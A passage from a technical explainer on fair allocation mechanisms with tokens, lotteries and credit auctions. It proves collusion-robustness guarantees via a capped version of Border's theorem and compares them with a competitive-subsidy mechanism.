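per round. But an award creates a value of at most 1, and only if someone wants the item, so total utility can't exceed the probability that someone does. That probability is $1 - \prod_j(1-\alpha_j)$, and therefore

$$\lambda \;\le\; 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j).$$

The proof does not rely on incentives, so the bound holds even for a principal who knows every agent's value in every round before the first one begins. The privacy of agents' values therefore does not make the worst case any worse. The bound is 75% for two agents with equal shares, 65% for ten, and approaches $1 - 1/e$ as the number of agents grows. Unequal shares raise it, to 84% in the example of the two labs.

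The mechanism in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* guarantees $1 - 1/e$ in equilibrium whatever the shares. For the two labs, this guarantee is only 63%, but the mechanism protects better against collusion. It charges only the winner, and the price rises with the number of agents who request the item.

### More tokens when values vary less

Agents can do much better than the worst case if their values are less extreme. With ten equal agents, the basic mechanism leaves the item unused 35% of the time, which is wasteful when the item is worth something to everyone in every round. The principal can reduce this waste by giving everyone more tokens. The equilibrium argument still works, but agents bid in a larger fraction of their best rounds.

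Suppose ten agents have equal shares and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each agent has enough tokens to bid in 10% of the rounds, she wins 6.5% of all rounds, at an average value of 0.95, and gets 65% of her ideal utility. If she has enough to bid in 27% of the rounds, she wins only 35% of her bids, but that is 9.6% of all rounds. Her average value in the rounds she wins falls to 0.865, and she gets 87% of her ideal utility. For evenly spread values, the shortfall from ideal utility shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)/n$ as the number of agents $n$ grows, if the principal increases the token supply suitably.

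But the principal has to know something about the value distributions to choose the right number of tokens. If nine rounds in ten were nearly worthless to every agent, the larger supply would lead agents to bid in many of those rounds too. Each agent would still win 35% of her bids, but that would now mean winning only 35% of the rounds that matter to her, and her utility would fall to about 35% of the ideal.

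## Strengthening the theorem to protect against collusion

With two agents, the lotteries from the last section already protect each agent from the other. The large lab can hurt the small one most by using all its tokens, which it already does in equilibrium, so the small lab still wins 84% of its bids. The same holds for the large lab. With three or more agents, an agent's opponents can also coordinate when they bid, and how much they can hurt it depends on which lotteries the principal has chosen.

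### The same winning chances without the protection

Suppose ten agents have equal shares. With an equal lottery among the bidders, each agent wins about 65% of her bids in equilibrium. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* describes other lotteries with the same interim probabilities. If agent 1 doesn't bid, the lottery is still equal. If she and exactly one other agent bid, she wins with probability 0.1. If she and at least two others bid, she always wins.

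| Others who bid | Probability in equilibrium | Agent 1's chance, equal lottery | Agent 1's chance, other lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.387 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two or more | 0.225 | 0.31 on average | 1 |

Both columns average to 0.651. But the other nine agents can avoid the last row by taking turns, so that never more than one of them bids in a round. They have enough tokens to cover 90% of the rounds this way. Agent 1 wins a tenth of her bids in those rounds and all her bids in the rest, so in total she wins

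$$0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19$$

of her bids. No other bidding strategy would help her, because her chance of winning is the same whenever she bids. Under the equal lottery, she would still win $0.9 \cdot 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$ of them.

With $n$ equal agents, this kind of lottery guarantees agent 1 less than $2/n$ of her ideal utility, but her equilibrium factor stays above 63% as $n$ grows. Border's condition can't distinguish the two sets of lotteries, because it depends only on the interim probabilities.

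The collusion would be hard to detect from any one agent's behavior, since each colluder bids in 10% of the rounds, just as in equilibrium. The colluders also don't need to want to harm agent 1, because colluding can benefit them. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and they give each turn to whoever values the round most, the average value of their turns is 0.9. Each colluder wins 99% of her bids under the lotteries that expose agent 1, so she gains about 0.089 per round, compared with about 0.062 in equilibrium.

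### What it costs to block a bid

To find lotteries that protect an agent, we can count how many tokens the others spend for each of her bids that they block. Agent $i$ follows the equilibrium strategy, so in every round she bids with probability $\alpha_i$, whatever happened before. The colluders must decide whether to bid without knowing whether she will.

If a single colluder $j$ bids, the group spends one token. That token blocks agent $i$ if she also bids and loses the lottery to $j$. If any lone rival wins such a lottery with probability at most $\bar p$, one token blocks at most $\bar p\,\alpha_i$ bids on average.

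If two or more colluders bid, the group spends at least two tokens. Even if agent $i$ then always loses, each token blocks at most $\alpha_i/2$ bids on average. When $\bar p$ is at least 1/2, this is no more than the per-token bound for a colluder bidding alone, so the principal has to limit only the lotteries between two bidders.

The colluders have about $(1-\alpha_i)T$ tokens, so they block at most $\bar p\,\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)T$ bids. Agent $i$ bids about $\alpha_i T$ times. She therefore wins at least a fraction

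$$1 - \bar p\,(1-\alpha_i)$$

of her bids. This is also the fraction of her ideal utility that she gets, because the colluders can't tell which of her good rounds are the best ones. They know at most how often she bids, so the rounds she wins are on average worth as much to her as the rounds she loses.

The argument works even if the colluders adapt their plan to what has happened so far, because the bound on blocked bids per token holds in every round. Lin and his co-authors use a concentration inequality for such adaptive processes to show that chance reduces the guarantee by at most order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

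The reserve tokens matter more when there are few rounds. In 10,000 rounds, each of ten equal agents receives about 235 tokens on top of the basic 1,000. Nine colluders can then place at least one bid in every round and two in some. Under the equal lottery, these extra bids lower the share of bids that agent $i$ wins from 55% to about 48%.

The colluders can also choose when to spend their tokens, so they could block agent $i$ heavily in the first rounds and leave her alone later. A guarantee about the average over all rounds would allow this. If the principal limits the number of bids up to each round, as in the mechanism that continues forever, the guarantee holds at every stage with high probability, apart from an error that shrinks with time.

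### A cap for every rival

The lower the principal sets $\bar p$, the better she protects agent $i$. A limit of 1/2 for every rival would guarantee $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha_i$ of ideal utility, and the equal lottery achieves this when all shares are equal. With unequal shares, such a limit can conflict with the interim probabilities needed in equilibrium. In the two-lab example, the small lab has to win 80% of the clashes.

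The paper therefore allows a lone rival to win more often against an agent with a larger share. When only agents $i$ and $j$ bid, agent $j$ may win with probability at most

$$\frac{1+\alpha_i}{2}.$$

Agent $i$'s guarantee becomes

$$1 - \frac{(1+\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_i)}{2} \;=\; \frac12 + \frac{\alpha_i^2}{2}.$$

The small lab may then win up to 90% of clashes with the large one, which is more than the required 80%. The two caps for any pair add up to more than 1, so the principal can satisfy both in any single clash. It is less obvious that she can satisfy the caps for all pairs and still let every agent win the same fraction of their own bids.

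### Border's condition with caps

Let $N = \prod_k (1-\alpha_k)$ be the probability that nobody bids. In equilibrium, every agent should win a fraction $1-N$ of her bids. Under Border's condition, the probability that someone in a group $I$ of agents wins is at most the probability that someone in the group bids.

The caps lower this limit. Suppose only agent $i$ from the group and agent $j$ from outside it bid. Agent $i$ can win with probability at most $(1+\alpha_j)/2$, so agent $j$ must win with probability at least $(1-\alpha_j)/2$. The group loses those rounds although one of its members bid. The probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ bid is

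$$N \cdot \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} \cdot \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}.$$

Multiplying by $(1-\alpha_j)/2$ cancels one denominator and leaves an unavoidable loss of $\tfrac12 N\,\alpha_j\,\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$ for this pair. We add up the losses over all such pairs, subtract them from Border's limit and rearrange. Let $X$ be the total share of the group $I$, so that the agents outside it hold $1-X$. Every group must then satisfy

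$$(1-N)\,X \;+\; \prod_{i\in I}(1-\alpha_i) \;+\; \frac{N(1-X)}{2} \sum_{i\in I}\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} \;\le\; 1.$$

Without the third term, this is Border's original condition.

The flow network shows that the new condition is also sufficient. In the network for Border's theorem, the edges from groups of bidders to single agents had no capacity limits. Now the edge from the pair $\{i,j\}$ to agent $j$ can carry at most $(1+\alpha_i)/2$ times the probability that exactly these two bid.

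As before, we look for the smallest cut with the agents in $I$ on the sink's side. If agent $i$ is in $I$ and agent $j$ is not, we can now leave the pair on the source's side and cut the capped edge to $i$. This edge has less capacity than the edge that supplies the pair, and the difference is exactly the loss calculated above. If both agents are in $I$, the two capped edges together have more capacity than the supply edge, so the pair stays on the sink's side. The argument for all other groups of bidders is the same as in Border's theorem. If the inequality holds for every $I$, no cut is too small, and by the max-flow min-cut theorem there are lotteries that respect all the caps and deliver the equilibrium probabilities.

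The same method works for caps on any agent's chance of winning in any lottery. When some members of $I$ bid, the chance that one of them wins is at most the sum of their caps or 1, whichever is smaller. This bound resembles the group capacities that Che and colleagues introduced for multi-unit auctions. Their capacities were given, but here the principal has to choose caps strict enough to deter collusion and loose enough to be feasible.

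### Reducing every case to one

We still have to prove the inequality for every list of shares and every group. To do this, we look at how its left side changes when we move part of one agent's share to another. A function of several numbers is Schur-concave if making the numbers more equal, without changing their sum, never lowers it, and Schur-convex if doing so never raises it. The left side is Schur-concave in the shares inside $I$ and Schur-convex in the shares outside.

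Take two agents inside the group, with shares $x$ and $x'$. Since

$$(1-x)(1-x') = 1 - (x+x') + xx',$$

the left side depends on how they divide a fixed total only through the product $xx'$. Collecting the terms with $xx'$ shows that a larger product never lowers the left side, so it is largest when the two shares are equal.

When the total is fixed, the shares outside the group affect the inequality only through $N$. Increasing $N$ reduces the first term by at least twice as much as it raises the third, so the left side is largest when $N$ is smallest. This happens when a single agent holds the entire outside share.

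The worst case for a group of $m$ agents with total share $X$ is therefore $m$ equal members facing one outsider with share $1-X$. We can add a member with a share of zero without changing anything and then even out the shares, so larger groups are at least as demanding. As $m$ grows, the left side approaches

$$1 - (1-X)\left[\,1 - e^{-X}\left(1 + X + \frac{X^2}{2}\right)\right].$$

The expression in parentheses consists of the first three terms of the series for $e^X$, so it is at most $e^X$. The bracket is then at least zero, and the left side is at most 1. This proves the inequality for all shares and groups. The paper proves the same bound separately for each $m$ using a derivative. The previous section's proof without caps used the first two terms of the series, in the form $1+s \le e^s$, but the caps require the third term as well.

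The inequality holds only narrowly in this limiting case. The left side is never more than about 0.01 below 1, and the gap is about 0.0001 if the outsider has a share of 0.9.

### Three agents

Suppose agent 1 has a share of 1/2 and agents 2 and 3 have 1/4 each. The probability that nobody bids is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34 = 0.281$, so the equilibrium factor is 0.719. The formula guarantees agent 1 a fraction $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 = 0.625$ of her ideal utility, and each of the others $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{32} = 0.531$.

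| Group | Chance a member should win | Chance a member bids | Loss from the caps | Left side of the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.359 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.930 |
| Agent 2 or agent 3 | 0.180 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.965 |
| Agent 1 and one other | 0.539 | 0.625 | 0.047 | 0.961 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.359 | 0.438 | 0.047 | 0.969 |
| All three | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0 | 1 |

The inequality holds for every group, so suitable lotteries exist. Among groups that exclude at least one agent, agents 2 and 3 together come closest to violating it, at 0.969.

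### The limit for this mechanism

Without changing the rules for tokens, the principal can't raise the guarantee much above one half when all shares are small. To see why, let the agents other than $i$ take turns as before, with each agent $j$ bidding in a fraction $\alpha_j$ of the rounds. Agent $i$ has no competition in the remaining fraction $\alpha_i$. If she beats agent $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$ when only the two of them bid, she wins a fraction

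$$\alpha_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j\,p_{ij}$$

of her bids, and her robustness factor can't exceed this number by more than a vanishing amount.

The principal can raise $p_{ij}$ only by lowering $p_{ji}$, since the two add up to 1. We therefore weight each agent's limit by her share and add the results. Each pair contributes $\alpha_i\alpha_j(p_{ij}+p_{ji}) = \alpha_i\alpha_j$, however the principal sets the lottery. If the mechanism guarantees every agent a fraction $\lambda$, then

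$$\lambda \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i^2 + \sum_{i<j}\alpha_i\alpha_j \;=\; \frac12 + \frac12\sum_i\alpha_i^2,$$

again apart from an error that vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

The limit is 0.55 for ten equal agents, reached by the equal lottery, and 0.84 for the two labs, reached by their own lottery. The general formula is much weaker for the two labs, where it guarantees the small lab only 52%, but it is useful because it holds for any list of shares.

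The example with three agents also has better lotteries than the formula suggests. It is small enough to work them out by hand.

| Who bids | Probability | Agent 1's chance | Agent 2's chance | Agent 3's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.625 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 0.094 | 0.375 | – | 0.625 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.031 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

These lotteries satisfy every cap, and each agent wins 71.9% of her bids in equilibrium. If agents 2 and 3 take turns against agent 1, they contest half of the rounds and win 62.5% of the clashes, so she wins 68.75% of her bids. If agents 1 and 3 take turns against agent 2, they block $0.5\cdot0.375 + 0.25\cdot0.5 = 0.3125$ of her bids, so she also wins 68.75%. In both cases, the colluding agents would block fewer bids if they bid at the same time. The limit for these shares is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot0.375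 = 0.6875$, so no other lotteries can guarantee all three agents more.

### Finding the lotteries

The caps provide this protection without changing the interim probabilities in equilibrium. The guarantee of one half is the same as in earlier mechanisms, but here the strategy that secures it is also the equilibrium strategy.

But the proof gives a formula for the lotteries only when there are two agents or all shares are equal. Otherwise, the principal has to find a flow through a network with a node for every group of agents. This is easy for ten agents, who can form 1,023 groups, but impractical for 50, who can form more than $10^{15}$. Simulating dynamic max-min fairness would produce lotteries with the right interim probabilities, but the chances in two-agent clashes might exceed the caps.

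Even checking how well a given set of lotteries protects an agent looks difficult when there are many agents, because the others can coordinate their bids in so many ways. The caps give a lower bound on this protection that holds however the others coordinate, so there is no need to search through the possibilities.

### Random bids in a first-price auction

Other mechanisms by the same research group give stronger protection without using Border's theorem. They make the price of winning depend on the bids or on the number of competitors. One is a repeated first-price auction with artificial credits. Agent $i$ receives $\alpha_i T$ credits, so together the agents have one credit per round, and only the winner pays.

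If an agent with a small share always bids the same amount $b$ in her good rounds, the others can bid just above $b$ and block her in about $1/b$ of the rounds. She then wins a fraction $1 - 1/b$ of her bids. If they don't block her, her credits run out after she wins a fraction $1/b$ of her good rounds. Raising $b$ increases the first fraction and decreases the second, so the best guarantee is one half, at $b=2$.

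Lin and colleagues use random bids to improve this to $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59. An agent with a small share gets this guarantee by drawing her bid uniformly between 0 and $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$ credits. The others do the most damage by bidding one credit in every round, which uses up their budget. The agent then outbids them 59% of the time and pays about 1.71 credits on average when she wins, so she spends an average of one credit per bid and just exhausts her own budget.

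Because the others can still choose exactly how much to bid, no strategy that draws its bids from the same distribution each time can guarantee more than 0.6 in this auction. The random bids don't form an equilibrium, but in any equilibrium that exists, each agent gets at least 59% of her ideal utility, because otherwise she would gain by switching to the random bids.

### Prices that depend on competition

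In a later paper on what they call competitive subsidies, Lin and colleagues again let agents decide only whether to request the item. The principal picks a winner at random from those who request it, with equal chances. If $k$ agents request the item, the winner pays

$$\bar b \cdot \frac{k}{k+1}$$

credits. With $\bar b = 8/3$, the price is 1.33 credits for a lone requester, 1.78 for the winner among two and 2 for the winner among three. This is connected to the random bids, because the highest of $k$ bids drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 averages $k/(k+1)$.

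Blocking an agent with a small share is equally expensive however many colluders request the item at once. When $k$ of them do, they usually pay $\bar b k/(k+1)$ credits for the round, and she would lose with probability $k/(k+1)$ if she also requested the item, so the ratio of price to losing probability is always $\bar b$. The colluders have about one credit per round to spend, so they can block at most a fraction $1/\bar b = 3/8$ of her requests, and she wins at least 5/8. In the token mechanism, by contrast, they could save tokens by bidding one at a time.

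A higher $\bar b$ would make blocking more expensive, but it would also exhaust the agent's own budget. With $\bar b = 8/3$, she spends exactly one credit per request on average if a single colluder at a time competes with her in three-quarters of the rounds. A numerical search over other ways of setting the price found none that gives her more than 62.5% if she follows the same simple strategy and has one of many equal shares. The general upper bound is only slightly higher, at $1-1/e$, or about 63.2%.

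At this price, requesting the item in one's best rounds is not an equilibrium. If everyone did so, an agent among many would spend only about 0.98 credits per request on average and would do better to spend the leftover credits on more requests. Raising $\bar b$ by about 2%, to roughly $e$, uses up the leftover credits and lowers the guarantee against collusion to $5/(3e)$, or about 61%.

Even with the higher price, an agent can gain by requesting too rarely. When she stays out, the others face fewer competitors, so their expected payment per request rises. They then run out of credits sooner, and she can win later rounds more easily. The principal therefore has to enforce a minimum number of requests and enters an agent in the lottery if she falls behind. With this rule, the simple strategy is an approximate equilibrium, and its equilibrium factor for $n$ equal agents is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, the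 same as in the mechanism based on Border's theorem.

### Unequal shares

In equilibrium, an equal lottery would disadvantage agents with small shares. The competitive-subsidy mechanism avoids this by splitting each agent into simulated agents of equal size. If all shares are multiples of $1/m$, an agent with share $k_i/m$ controls $k_i$ of the $m$ simulated agents. She decides only whether at least one of them should request the item, and the principal draws at random which ones do. This prevents her from coordinating their requests to her advantage.

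The equilibrium factor is then $1-(1-1/m)^m$, as if there were $m$ equal agents. The mechanism does not benefit when a few large agents collide less often than many small ones would. Lin and colleagues point out that the earlier mechanism, with its factor of $1-\prod_j(1-\alpha_j)$, can do better here.

| Fair shares | Equilibrium factor, Border lotteries | Equilibrium factor, competitive subsidies |
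|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with 0.1 each | 65% | 65% |
| 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 | 72% | 68% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 84% | 67% |
| One agent with 0.9, ten with 0.01 each | 91% | 63% |

If values take the worst-case form, every agent in the second and third rows gets more from the best Border lotteries, even when the others collude against her, than she would get from competitive subsidies in equilibrium. The two labs get 84% of their ideal utility, and the three agents get 68.75%, slightly more than the 68.4% they would get with subsidies.

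The choice is harder in the last row. The Border lotteries raise everyone's equilibrium factor from 63% to 91%, but their proven guarantee for a small agent is only about 50% if the others collude, compared with about 61% under competitive subsidies. The principal would also have to prepare lotteries for more than 2,000 groups of bidders, while competitive subsidies require only a price formula and an equal draw among 100 simulated agents.
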